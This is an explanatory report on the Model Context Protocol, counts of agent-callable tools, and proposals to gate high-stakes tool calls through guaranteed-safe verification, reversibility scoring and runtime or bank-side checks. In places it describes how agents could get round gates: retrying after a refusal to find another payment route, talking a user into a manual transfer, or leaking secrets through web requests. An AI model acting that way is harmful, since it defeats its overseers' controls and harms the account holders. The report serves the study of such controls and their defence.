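# Standard Tool Protocols, the Growth of Agent-Callable Services, and the Gating of High-Stakes Actions

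## How agents call tools, and the proposal to guard only high-stakes actions

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes some output, the program acts on it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. A language model alone produces only text, so the program gives it tools that let it do things like book a flight or delete a file. A tool is a named function with a description and an input schema, which formally specifies the arguments the function accepts. A tool call is one use of a tool with particular arguments, and its effect is the change it causes in the outside world.

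Developers used to connect tools to agents one at a time. Many now use a connector protocol, a shared standard that lets any compatible agent discover and call any compatible tool. The most widely used open protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the number of tools available through it has grown rapidly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

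This growth matters for a proposal in AI safety. Developers would leave most of an agent's actions unverified and put strict checks, backed by mathematical proofs if possible, on the few whose effects could be severe and hard to undo. Whether such checks can keep up with this growth depends first on how a tool call gets from the model to the outside world.

### The path of a tool call

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, such as a chat assistant or a coding environment. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host opens a separate client, a small connector, for each server, so that no server can read the whole conversation or see into another server. Only the host holds the full history, and it is responsible for enforcing security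 policy and the user's consent.

A call begins with discovery. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with its tool definitions. The host places these in the model's context, where the model reads them as text alongside whatever the user has asked for. Here is a definition for an invented payment tool, in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

```json
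{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Pay a supplier from the company account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_eur": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount_eur"]
  }
}
```

If the user asks the agent to settle an invoice, the model picks this tool and writes the arguments. The host turns the choice into a request and forwards it through the client:

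```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Northgate Paper Ltd", "amount_eur": 1840 }
  }
}
```

The opening line refers to JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a function. A real request also carries the protocol version and some facts about the client in a `_meta` field, which the example omits. The server then validates the arguments, contacts the bank's own programming interface, and sends back a result. The host passes the result to the model, which either finishes or chooses another call.

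The server's author writes the tool's description, such as "Pay a supplier", and nothing in the definition ensures that the code does what the description says. The schema constrains only the form of the arguments, such as requiring a string or a whole number, so a payment to a fraudster can satisfy it as well as a payment to a legitimate supplier. However, the model has no direct access to the bank. Its request must pass through the host, the client, the server and the bank's systems before any money moves, and any of them could refuse it. MCP's designers recommend that the client show the model any error from the tool, so that the model can adjust its arguments and try again. This is sensible when the error is a mistyped date, but an agent may also learn enough from a refusal to look for another way to make the payment.

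The set of tools can change while the agent is running. A server may add or withdraw tools and notify its clients, and it may show different tools to callers with different permissions. A review of an agent's tools therefore covers only the tools available at the time of the review.

The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model decides when to call them. They also recommend that a person always be able to deny a call. The specification's overview page goes further and says that hosts "must" obtain explicit consent before any tool runs, but the word is in lower case, and under the specification's own convention only the capitalised form creates a requirement. The same page states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level and leaves them to the people who build hosts and servers.

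### One protocol in place of many integrations

Suppose M applications run agents that might use N services. Without a shared standard, each application needs its own connector for each service, or M × N custom integrations in total. A shared protocol reduces this to roughly M + N, because each application implements the protocol once and each service publishes one server. For 10 applications and 1,000 services, that means about 1,010 integrations instead of 10,000.

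Agent-callable services multiply because a shared protocol reduces the work of adding each new one. Before, to reach ten applications, the owner of a new service had to persuade ten development teams to each write a connector. Now the owner, or any volunteer, writes one server, and every compatible host can use it immediately. The old arrangement was wasteful, but it could help with safety because someone on the application's side had to write each connector, and so knew that the service existed and roughly what it did. With a shared protocol, nobody on that side has to write a connector, so an agent can call a tool that its developers have never heard of.

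Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP as an open standard on 25 November 2024, saying it wanted to reduce the work of building custom connectors. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP, borrowing some ideas from an earlier protocol that lets code editors support many programming languages. OpenAI had offered function calling and ChatGPT plug-ins since 2023, but those needed connectors specific to one vendor. The first release of MCP came with ready-made servers for narrow tools (Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git and the Postgres database) and for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser and so gives agents access to the entire web.

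Competitors took up MCP within months. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced in April that it would follow. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. No single laboratory now owns the standard, which makes it more attractive to build on. But anyone who wants to change the protocol to make it safer has to persuade a community of maintainers and then thousands of implementers.

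The largest technical change came on 28 July 2026, when the maintainers made the protocol stateless. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide written for the foundation (Jaiswal, 2026), explains that MCP started as a link between one desktop application and a program on the same computer, where a lasting connection worked well. The client and server exchanged opening messages, the server issued a session identifier, and every later request carried it. Large deployments run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. Unless the copies shared a store of sessions, each client had to keep using the copy that held its session. The new version removes the opening exchange and the session. Each request now contains everything a server needs to answer it, so any copy can respond.

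According to the release announcement of Model Context Protocol (2026), a call over the web now has to state its method and the tool's name in the headers, which are short labels sent outside the body of a request. A gateway, a program that inspects traffic on the network path, can therefore permit or block a call by tool name without opening the body. Servers can also have chosen arguments copied into headers, but only simple ones such as whole numbers and strings. In the protocol's May release candidate, servers reject any request whose headers and body disagree, because otherwise an agent could name one tool in the headers and call another in the body.

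The other consequence is that the protocol no longer links one call to the next. If a server needs continuity, say for a shopping basket, it returns an identifier as ordinary text, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. The maintainers like this because the model can see and reason about the identifier. But a gate receives each call without its history, so anyone who wants to judge a call against earlier ones has to keep a separate record.

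### Guaranteed-safe AI

The proposal to guard only high-stakes actions is easiest to understand as a scaled-back version of a more demanding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, described a family of approaches that would give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety, much as engineers certify aircraft and nuclear plants. The paper considers testing alone too weak for this, because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways past its precautions within a day of it.

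The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the best case, this evidence is a proof that anyone can check.

The payment agent shows why all three are necessary. A specification might forbid any transfer that leaves the company unable to pay its staff. The call contains only a payee and an amount, so checking it against that rule requires a model of the account that includes the balance, the payments already under way, and the date wages are due. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas safety usually concerns relations between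 inputs and outcomes.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. In the paper's simple example, someone has proved a system safe over n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum probability is about 98% for 20 steps and about 37% for 1,000 steps, a number that an agent working for hours can easily reach.

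The paper also ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through several kinds of testing, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read. It calls for level 8 or above for strong guarantees, but acknowledges that this currently takes highly specialised labour even for simple properties of ordinary software. The hope is that AI systems that only prove theorems will take over much of that labour. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of code can do the checking.

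In the full framework, the verifier has to approve every output before it can affect the world. Engineers can imagine writing the specification for an autopilot or a warehouse robot, but one for a general assistant is much harder to write. Dalrymple and colleagues take the rule that a chatbot should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on so many facts about the person who follows it that the world model would have to be enormous. One could forbid only the advice that the system itself believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" also has unclear boundaries, and a measurable proxy for it may track actual harm in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy. The highest level on the paper's scale for specifications is one that encodes everything humans might want in every context,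 and an assistant that answers email, writes code and plans holidays would need something close to that.

The paper does not regard this as fatal. It argues that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal account of what the system should do, and that better AI will help people write and criticise specifications. That is a fair answer to a rival research programme, but less help to a company that deploys an assistant this year without such a specification and whose agents already have access to its bank account.

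### Verifying only the calls that matter most

The same paper predicts that partial successes will come early and be worth having. It lists tasks that need no elaborate specification, such as building a computer that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These narrow guarantees cover particular dangerous effects and don't require a theory of good advice.

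Selective gating applies that idea to agents. A gate is a check that can stop a tool call before it takes effect, and a high-stakes action is a tool call whose effect could be severe and hard to undo. Most of an assistant's work is reading, searching, drafting and calculating, where a mistake usually does little harm and somebody can correct it. A small part consists of calls that move money, destroy data or operate machinery, and the proposal is to put a strict gate in front of only these. Unlike "never be harmful", a rule such as "pay no more than €5,000 a day, and only to suppliers on the approved list" can be stated formally in a line of code, and a verifier can check it against a modest model of one account. If only twenty of an agent's thousand steps need a guarantee, and the other 980 cannot do serious damage, then n in (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> falls from 1,000 to 20, and the probability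 of avoiding a serious failure is much higher.

There is a good argument for putting the guard at the tools. Stein observes that the underlying model determines how inclined an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that inclination turns into harmful action. Agents in commercial use were able to delete live databases and expose patient records because they had tools for irreversible actions. An agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its user, as Stein also notes, but it cannot act itself. The proposal does not guard against this kind of deception. If an assistant talks a person into making a ruinous transfer by hand, the gate won't stop the transfer because the assistant makes no tool call.

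The retreat has a price in theory too. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification. Selective gating gives that up for every call outside the guarded set, and replaces it with an assumption that those calls are harmless enough to ignore. For the proposal to deliver what it promises, three things have to hold:

1. Someone or something can recognise the high-stakes actions.
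2. Every one of them passes through the gate.
3. The gate decides correctly which to allow.

Security engineers call the second complete mediation, because guarding one route to an action protects little if another is left unguarded. Proof can help with the third, since it concerns a specific check on a specific request.

The success rates for these conditions multiply. Of all the high-stakes calls that should be stopped, the system recognises a share r as high-stakes. A share c of those reach the gate, and the gate refuses a share d of those that reach it. The system therefore stops r × c × d of the total. If each share is 95%, it stops about 86%. With a perfect gate (d = 1) and no way round it (c = 1), it still stops only 95%, because it doesn't recognise the other 5% as high-stakes and so never sends them for checking. A mathematical proof can raise d, at best to 1 relative to the world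 model, but it doesn't raise r. r is also the share most vulnerable to growth in the number of tools, because each new tool is one more thing for the system to recognise.

### Three places for a gate

The invoice payment could be gated at several points, which differ in who controls the gate and what that party can see.

A protocol-layer gate relies on fields or steps that the connector protocol defines. The payment server's developer could attach a tool annotation, an optional label that describes the tool as, for example, destructive, and the host could hold back any call to a tool with that label. Or the server could pause mid-call and have the host ask the user a question, a step called elicitation in MCP. Both methods use information in a standard form, so one design could in principle work for every host and server. Some program still has to read the label or ask the question, and act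 on the answer.

A runtime gate sits in the software between the model and the tools. It may be a network gateway, a policy engine that compares each call with written rules, or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach). The organisation that runs the agent usually maintains the gate. For the invoice, a policy engine could read the payee and amount, look up the approved suppliers, and refuse the call before it reaches the payment server. A gate inside the host can also use the conversation and the agent's earlier calls, which a server cannot access.

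A resource-side gate belongs to the owner of what the agent acts on, such as the bank that holds the account, the cloud provider that stores the database, or the manufacturer of the DNA synthesiser. The bank can cap daily transfers or require a second approval for a new payee without knowing about MCP or the agent. It knows the account's balance and history, and it sees the request as an instruction to move money, whatever the tool was called, but it does not see what the user originally asked for.

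## How many tools agents can call, and what those tools do

One server can count as 1, 2, 4, 10, 40 or 6,000, depending on the unit. Suppose the author of the invented payment server publishes it in the official MCP registry, the public catalogue that the protocol's maintainers run, and then releases three updates. The registry now holds four entries for that server. Two marketplaces, which are catalogues that companies or volunteers run, also list it. The server offers ten tools. Each month, agents call `send_payment` forty times, and a package repository records 6,000 downloads because two hundred machines install a fresh copy every night.

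Published totals for 2026 differ for the same reason, ranging from under 20,000 to over 1.3 million. A gate has to handle tool calls, and whoever configures it has to know which tools agents can call. Registry entries and downloads matter only as evidence about those calls and tools.

### Entries, servers, projects and tools

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, copied the official registry on 27 July 2026 and asked every server with a web address for its list of tools, without calling any of the tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied the registry again in August. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, later counted the projects that the registry's records point to on GitHub, the main code-sharing site.

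Two other studies looked beyond the official registry. Up to June 2026, *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) searched directories, package repositories and public code for anything that looked like a server. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) made the widest search. It gathered listings from 17 marketplaces, traced them to their source code and extracted the tool definitions.

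| Unit | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the official registry, 27 July | 59,625 | Trofimov and Novikov |
| Distinct servers in the official registry, 27 July | 18,688 | Trofimov and Novikov |
| Distinct servers in the official registry, August | 21,643 | Kraishan |
| GitHub repositories in the official registry, later in 2026 | 29,242 | Yao and colleagues |
| Candidate server projects, June | 78,302 | Tounoussi and colleagues |
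| Listings in 17 marketplaces | 368,754 | Tang and colleagues |
| Distinct projects behind those listings | 124,267 | Tang and colleagues |
| Tools that reachable servers returned, 27 July | 98,291 | Trofimov and Novikov |
| Tools defined in the projects' source code | 1,328,233 | Tang and colleagues |

The registry keeps a separate entry for each version of a server, so it held about three times as many entries as servers. Marketplaces also inflate the total because the same project appears in about three of them on average. Tang and colleagues also dropped listings without a usable public repository, and one marketplace, AgentForge, shrank from 15,049 listings to 57. This filter removes dead links, but it also removes working servers whose owners keep their code private.

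A registry record normally points to one repository, but a repository can hold several servers, so the 29,242 repositories suggest that the registry had grown by at least half since late July. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that it had already grown from 3,510 active servers on 30 April to 18,966 on 28 July, doubling about every five weeks. Much of this rise probably came from authors registering servers that already existed elsewhere. Stein noted that in February the official registry was still roughly a tenth the size of Smithery, one of the marketplaces.

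The two tool counts only partly overlap. Half of the registry's servers have no web address, because users download them and run them on their own machines, and Trofimov and Novikov left these out. Their 98,291 tools come from the 4,838 servers that responded, with a median of 11 tools each. The other count's 1.3 million tools come from the source code of 110,482 projects, about 12 per project, whether or not the project runs.

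### Stein's count of 177,436 tools

These snapshots do not show how the number of tools changed over time. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and the University of Oxford, reconstructed how it changed between MCP's release and February 2026.

Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mention "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (a project's introductory document) and that at least one user had starred (bookmarked). More servers came from Smithery. To check coverage, Stein took servers from two lists of prominent ones and found that the first two sources already included all of them. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred projects, used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose README or description clearly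 defined their tools. That left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with a total of 177,436 tools.

The total is based on what developers wrote about their servers, so it misses undocumented tools and may include some that do not work. Tang and colleagues found 7.5 times as many tools, but they read source code instead of READMEs and drew on far more catalogues, so the difference does not measure growth since February.

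Stein dates each tool by when its server was created. By that measure, the number of public tools rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase in 13 months, or a doubling every 2.5 months. This doubling time is calculated from the two endpoints alone, and both are imperfect. The early total is too high because it includes tools added later to existing servers. For example, a tool added in September 2025 to a server created in December 2024 counts as a December tool. The final total omits tools added after 1 October 2025 to servers created before that month, because Stein read those servers' documentation only once, on that date. Both errors make growth look slower than it was. Servers deleted before Stein collected the data make growth look faster, because they are missing from the early totals.

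Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the tools, and 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model in 81% of cases on whether a tool reads data, reasons or acts, and in 78% on the kind of work a server supports. Six raters agreed with it in 72% of cases on whether a server gives access to a narrow or an open-ended environment.

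The raters also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It was 0.7 for the first question and about 0.3 for the other two. Even trained raters were inconsistent in distinguishing narrow from general-purpose tools, so any trend in general-purpose tools is less certain than a trend in action tools.

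### What the tools do

In Stein's scheme, perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a mailbox or a bank balance. Perception tools make up 51% of all tools, action tools 36% and reasoning tools 13%. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Selective gating mainly concerns action tools, although most of them do nothing more serious than edit a file.

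A narrow-purpose tool works in a fixed environment, such as one company's programming interface. A general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a command line, gives an agent access to an open-ended environment. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads but stayed at about 21% of published servers. Of the general-purpose server downloads, 94% involved action tools. The number of published tools is a poor measure of what agents can do, because a single browser tool reaches every website the user can log in to.

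The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Some pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal. Others transfer cryptocurrency directly, which Stein considers riskier because such transfers are harder to reverse and less regulated. The 34-fold rise in payment servers is close to the 36-fold rise in all tools. Comparing servers with tools is rough, but it gives no sign that payments grew faster than everything else. The number of payment servers still matters more than their share to anyone who has to keep track of them.

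To estimate stakes more broadly, Stein matched action tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US government jobs database that includes workers' survey ratings of how their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools matched occupations in the middle of this scale, such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with many more action tools than other occupations with comparable stakes. Stein also found a few servers for medication management, tax filing and drone navigation. However, each rating covers a whole occupation, and a tool may do only a harmless part of the job. For example, the medical tools in the data processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

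The studies disagree about which fields the tools serve. Stein assigns 67% of them to software and other IT work, and 18% to business, finance and customer service. Tang and colleagues find that 85% of tools serve fields other than software development. The two studies collected different servers, but differences in their categories probably explain much of the gap. Stein's largest category covers designing, running and maintaining information systems of any kind, so a classifier could place almost any tool that queries a database there. Tang and colleagues sort tools by the operation each tool performs and what it acts on. The higher figure for software is therefore weak evidence that agents will act mostly on code, where version control makes many mistakes reversible.

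Coding agents now help to write many of the tools. Stein looked for traces of them in each project's history, such as a change that names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author. Among new servers, the share with such traces in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector flagged 85 READMEs as AI-written, and Stein's method had found traces in only 24 of those projects. However, a developer can have a chatbot write the README and still write the code by hand. MCP had already reduced the work of adding a service to writing one server, and coding agents have now made that easy too, so the supply of tools depends less and less on how many programmers want to write them.

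### Downloads and calls

None of these studies counts all tool calls made over MCP, because most calls pass between private hosts and servers that don't report them. As a substitute, Stein used downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard package registries for JavaScript and Python. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and there are several reasons to interpret the figures cautiously.

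Downloads measure installations rather than use. A company that rebuilds a test machine every night adds 30 downloads a month even if its agent never calls the server, while a server installed once and called a thousand times a day adds one. Downloads also leave out remote servers, which need no installation, cached copies, private mirrors, and the ready-made connectors inside chat applications. An office worker who connects an assistant to a calendar probably uses one of those connectors. Stein therefore suggests that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, and less what companies use in routine production.

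Estimating the share of each kind of tool requires a further assumption, because package repositories record downloads of servers, not tools. Stein counts one download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose a browser server has 20 action tools and 5 perception tools. Each download adds 20 to the action total and 5 to the perception total, even if the agent only takes screenshots. A server with many tools therefore adds more to the totals than an equally popular server with few.

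Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On NPM, the 13 most popular servers (1% of those with data) account for 79% of server downloads, and on PyPI the top 1% account for 43%. If the classifier mislabelled two or three of these servers, the trends would look different. Stein attributes much of the rise in action tools to software that operates a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. The increase from 27% to 65% may therefore largely reflect the popularity of a few products.

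Servers from legally registered companies offer under 5% of the tools in the data but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. This concentration makes selective gating easier, because a security team could cover most installations by reviewing a few dozen popular servers. Those reviews might not cover most of the risk, however, since an agent could lose a lot of money through a single obscure payment server.

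Developers have to name a server in a configuration file to use it, so these files provide further evidence of use. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 such declarations in public code and matched 5,975 of them to servers in their collection, which gave 5,138 distinct pairs of a project and a server. Even if every pair involved a different server, fewer than 7% of the 78,302 candidates would appear in any of these files. Most companies keep their configuration private, so the real share is higher, but most published servers probably have few users or none. Tounoussi and colleagues also point out that a declaration does not show that an agent ever called the server.

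The closest thing to a measure of tool calls in this literature is a study of OpenRouter that Stein cites. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers access models from many companies. By late 2025, tool calling there had risen to about 15% of all tokens, the small units of text that models process. The figure covers one platform, combines every kind of tool, and measures the volume of text, so we can't use it to determine how many calls there were or what they did.

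### Dead projects, dominant publishers and duplicates

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces between 26 July and 12 September 2025, and discarded 8,890 of them (52%) as invalid or of little value. The discarded entries included placeholders with an empty README, unmodified forks (copies of another project), and entries with no runnable code. At MCP Market, only 26% of entries passed the filter. A manual check of 500 entries found the filter 93.5% accurate at detecting invalid servers.

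One of the filter's rules excludes projects as abandoned if nobody has changed them for 12 months. MCP was less than ten months old when the crawl ended, so this rule cannot have removed any abandoned MCP servers.

Later studies tested whether servers respond, which is a better guide to what an agent can call. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) tested a random sample of 400 servers that are listed in the official registry and installed from NPM. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client. Another 13.3% lacked credentials, such as a password for the underlying service, and might have worked for a real customer, while 37.5% never started. In a separate, hand-picked set, 66.7% of servers responded, so studies that begin with well-known servers overstate how many work.

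Trofimov and Novikov obtained tools from 4,838 of the 9,234 servers with a web address, or 52%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed only about 640 active servers on the internet in the same month, but it searched different sources and calls its total a conservative lower bound.

If about half of the published servers do not work, agents can call far fewer tools than the totals suggest. The effect on growth is smaller. If a fixed share w of N published tools works, the number of working tools is wN, which doubles as fast as N. With w = ½, the working total lags the published total by one doubling, or about 2.5 months at the rate implied by Stein's figures. The growth would be illusory only if w were falling quickly. Guo and colleagues rejected about half of the entries in 2025, and about half of the servers failed to respond in 2026. The tests differ too much to compare properly, but they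 show no sign that w has collapsed.

A few publishers can also distort the totals. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, the publisher Pipeworx accounts for 1,274 of the responding servers and 44,227 tools (45% of the total). Without it, 54,064 tools remain. Averages across all tools can therefore reflect one company's template more than the habits of thousands of developers. This matters especially for the risk labels that servers attach to their tools.

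Duplication among tools is harder to measure. Afsar compared the descriptions of 2,766 tools by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring the angle between the lists, a standard test of text similarity. Only 2.8% were near-duplicates, all of them on the same server as the tool they resembled. This suggests that the ecosystem does not consist largely of copied tools.

Tang and colleagues asked whether tools do the same job, however their authors describe them. They sorted the 1.3 million tools into 58,915 capabilities, each one operation on one kind of resource, and found that 98.5% of tools had at least one functional alternative. For example, eighteen tools from different servers send an email through Gmail. The two results are compatible because two programmers can describe the same operation in different words. The grouping is imperfect, as Tang and colleagues judged only 85%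 of the pairs in a sample to be truly comparable, but it suggests that agents can do far fewer different things than there are tools. However, nearly a quarter of the capabilities have only one tool, so there are also many unusual operations.

Many tools also add no new operations. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 116 official servers, which found that 89% relied wholly or partly on a programming interface that the service already offered. Of their tools, 92% were bare wrappers, which passed a request to that interface and did little else. For example, a wrapper around a bank's payment interface lets an agent use an existing way to move money. The servers exposed a median of only 19% of the available operations, so their owners could add many more tools without building any new service.

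The public totals omit the private tools that companies build for their own agents, so Stein treats the count as a lower bound on what agents can do. None of these studies draws on the catalogues of commercial integration services such as Zapier, which sells ready-made connections between business applications. If such a service offers an MCP server, a marketplace lists it as one server, no matter how many applications an agent can reach through it.

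## What makes a tool call high-stakes

A company can't work out how many gates it needs by counting tools, because the same tool can do harmless and ruinous things. Suppose an office assistant has three tools:

- The payment tool can move €5 or €500,000.
- The database tool runs any statement in SQL, the standard language for databases, so the agent can use it to look up one customer or to delete them all.
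- The email tool can send a birthday greeting or the user's resignation.

The two calls in each pair use the same tool with different arguments, but their stakes are very different. Even identical calls can have different stakes. A statement that deletes every customer record does no harm on a practice copy of the database. A payment of €500,000 may go to a fraudster or to the company's own savings account, and an email that reads "Yes, I accept" may confirm a lunch or a contract. The tool and its arguments limit the possible effects, but the stakes depend on which effect follows.

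### Three ways to specify high-stakes actions

The simplest specification is a list of tool names. The gate needs only the name, which every call contains, and whoever configures the host can write the list from the tools' descriptions. But such a gate treats both calls in each pair alike, so it gets all three examples wrong. If `send_payment` is on the list, someone must approve every €5 payment, and if it isn't, €500,000 goes through unchecked. A tool can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers by how reversible their effects are. During a review of these ratings, an AI assistant proposed rating `browser_find` as having no effect, overlooking an option that makes the tool write its output to a file.

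A specification can also cover the arguments, for example "any payment above €1,000". The gate then has to interpret them, including whether an amount is in euros or cents. The tool's developer can supply that information, and the organisation can set the limit. Checking arguments in this way separates the two payments. It is less reliable for the database, because a statement that begins with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading, can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore relax the gate only for narrowly defined safe forms, and treat any call they don't recognise as irreversible. Their software followed these rules in all 738 test cases, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the tests don't show that the rules are right.

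The email pair is even harder for this gate, which treats a resignation like any other text. A search for "resign" would flag a message about a minister's resignation but miss "Friday will be my last day".

The remaining option is to specify the effect in context, such as "anything that ends the user's employment". The gate must then predict what the call will change, and no single party has all the information for that. The bank knows whether the payee is new, the host has the conversation, and only the user knows whether they meant to resign. With enough of this information, a gate can distinguish the live database from the practice copy. It can still misclassify the email, because its effect depends partly on how the recipient responds.

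Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that judges one aspect of the effect, whether the agent could undo it. For every tool that changes data, a person writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what loss. Before each such call, the software reads the current state of the database and looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one. Each step *u* in the sequence gets a score φ(*u*):

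- φ(*u*) = *w* if the step restores the earlier state exactly, where *w* (at most 1) is the author's confidence in the entry.
- φ(*u*) = *w* if the step works only under some condition and that condition holds now, and 0 if it doesn't hold.
- φ(*u*) = *w*(1 − ℓ) if the step only compensates for the effect, where ℓ represents a loss such as a cancellation fee.
- φ(*u*) = 0 if nothing undoes the effect.

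The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. The gate refuses the call if that score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete sequence. Suppose an agent tries to book a flight that it could later cancel for a fee. With *w* = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the gate allows the booking. If ℓ is 0.2 instead, the score drops to 0.76 and the gate refuses the booking.

On simulated customer-service tasks, this gate raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but one of the stronger models fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks. A likely reason for the drop is that customers often want things that are hard to undo. Kang and colleagues point out that their recoverability score measures only how recoverable an effect is. It doesn't indicate whether a call is safe or authorised by the user,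 and the task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

A language model can consider more context than hand-written entries allow, but its decisions may vary. Cursor, which makes a coding environment, uses a classifier that can inspect the user's workspace before it allows or blocks an action. When the classifier allowed the same case six times and blocked it four times, Cursor's developers usually concluded the policy or prompt was underspecified. A gate based on an action's effects therefore needs a clear definition of high-stakes effects.

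### Severity, reversibility, numbers and compensation

The obvious criteria for whether a tool call is high-stakes are how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible, and whether compensation could make up for it. Waghmare and Sufi's scale combines reversibility and compensation.

| Class | What someone can do afterwards | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
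| R0 | Nothing to undo | Reading a database row | Act |
| R1 | Restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Reach an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recover only with human help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can access an account | Ask every time |
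| R4 | Neither recall the effect nor compensate for it | Emailing a document to an outsider | Never act without approval |

An agent that posts a password on a public web page deletes nothing, so a gate that checks only for deletions lets the call through. Removing the post doesn't help much, because someone may already have copied the password. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. They also require that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it, and a leak fails that condition. Changing the password limits further damage but doesn't recover what an intruder took in the meantime, and some leaked information, such as a patient's medical record, can't be replaced at all.

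An agent can also leak a secret through a call that looks like a read, because a request for a web page can include the secret in the address. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which an attack on an agent succeeded and they could identify the call responsible. A rule requiring approval before every write would have caught 18 of those calls. A guard that also treated web requests as possible leaks would have caught all 29 and added nine approval requests across 1,209 ordinary runs. The evidence is limited because the runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it is impossible to tell from a recording what an agent would have done after a refusal.

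Deleting data that has a backup looks destructive but may do little lasting harm. The harm depends on what the backup is missing. For example, if a shop takes 30 orders an hour and backs up its order table at midnight, and its agent deletes the table at 4 p.m., the backup is missing 480 orders.

Restoring a backup can also destroy work that someone did after the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file, followed by someone else's edit to another paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before either edit. This returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the other person's work. Removing only the agent's edit preserved the later work. When both edits changed the same line, however, this method could not separate them and left the file as it was.

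In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, the same action was reversible in some conditions and not in others. They typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in an ordinary text box, Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor. The test set-ups differed in more than the browser, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats reversibility as a structural property of a task, fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task starts, but these results suggest that this is too simple.

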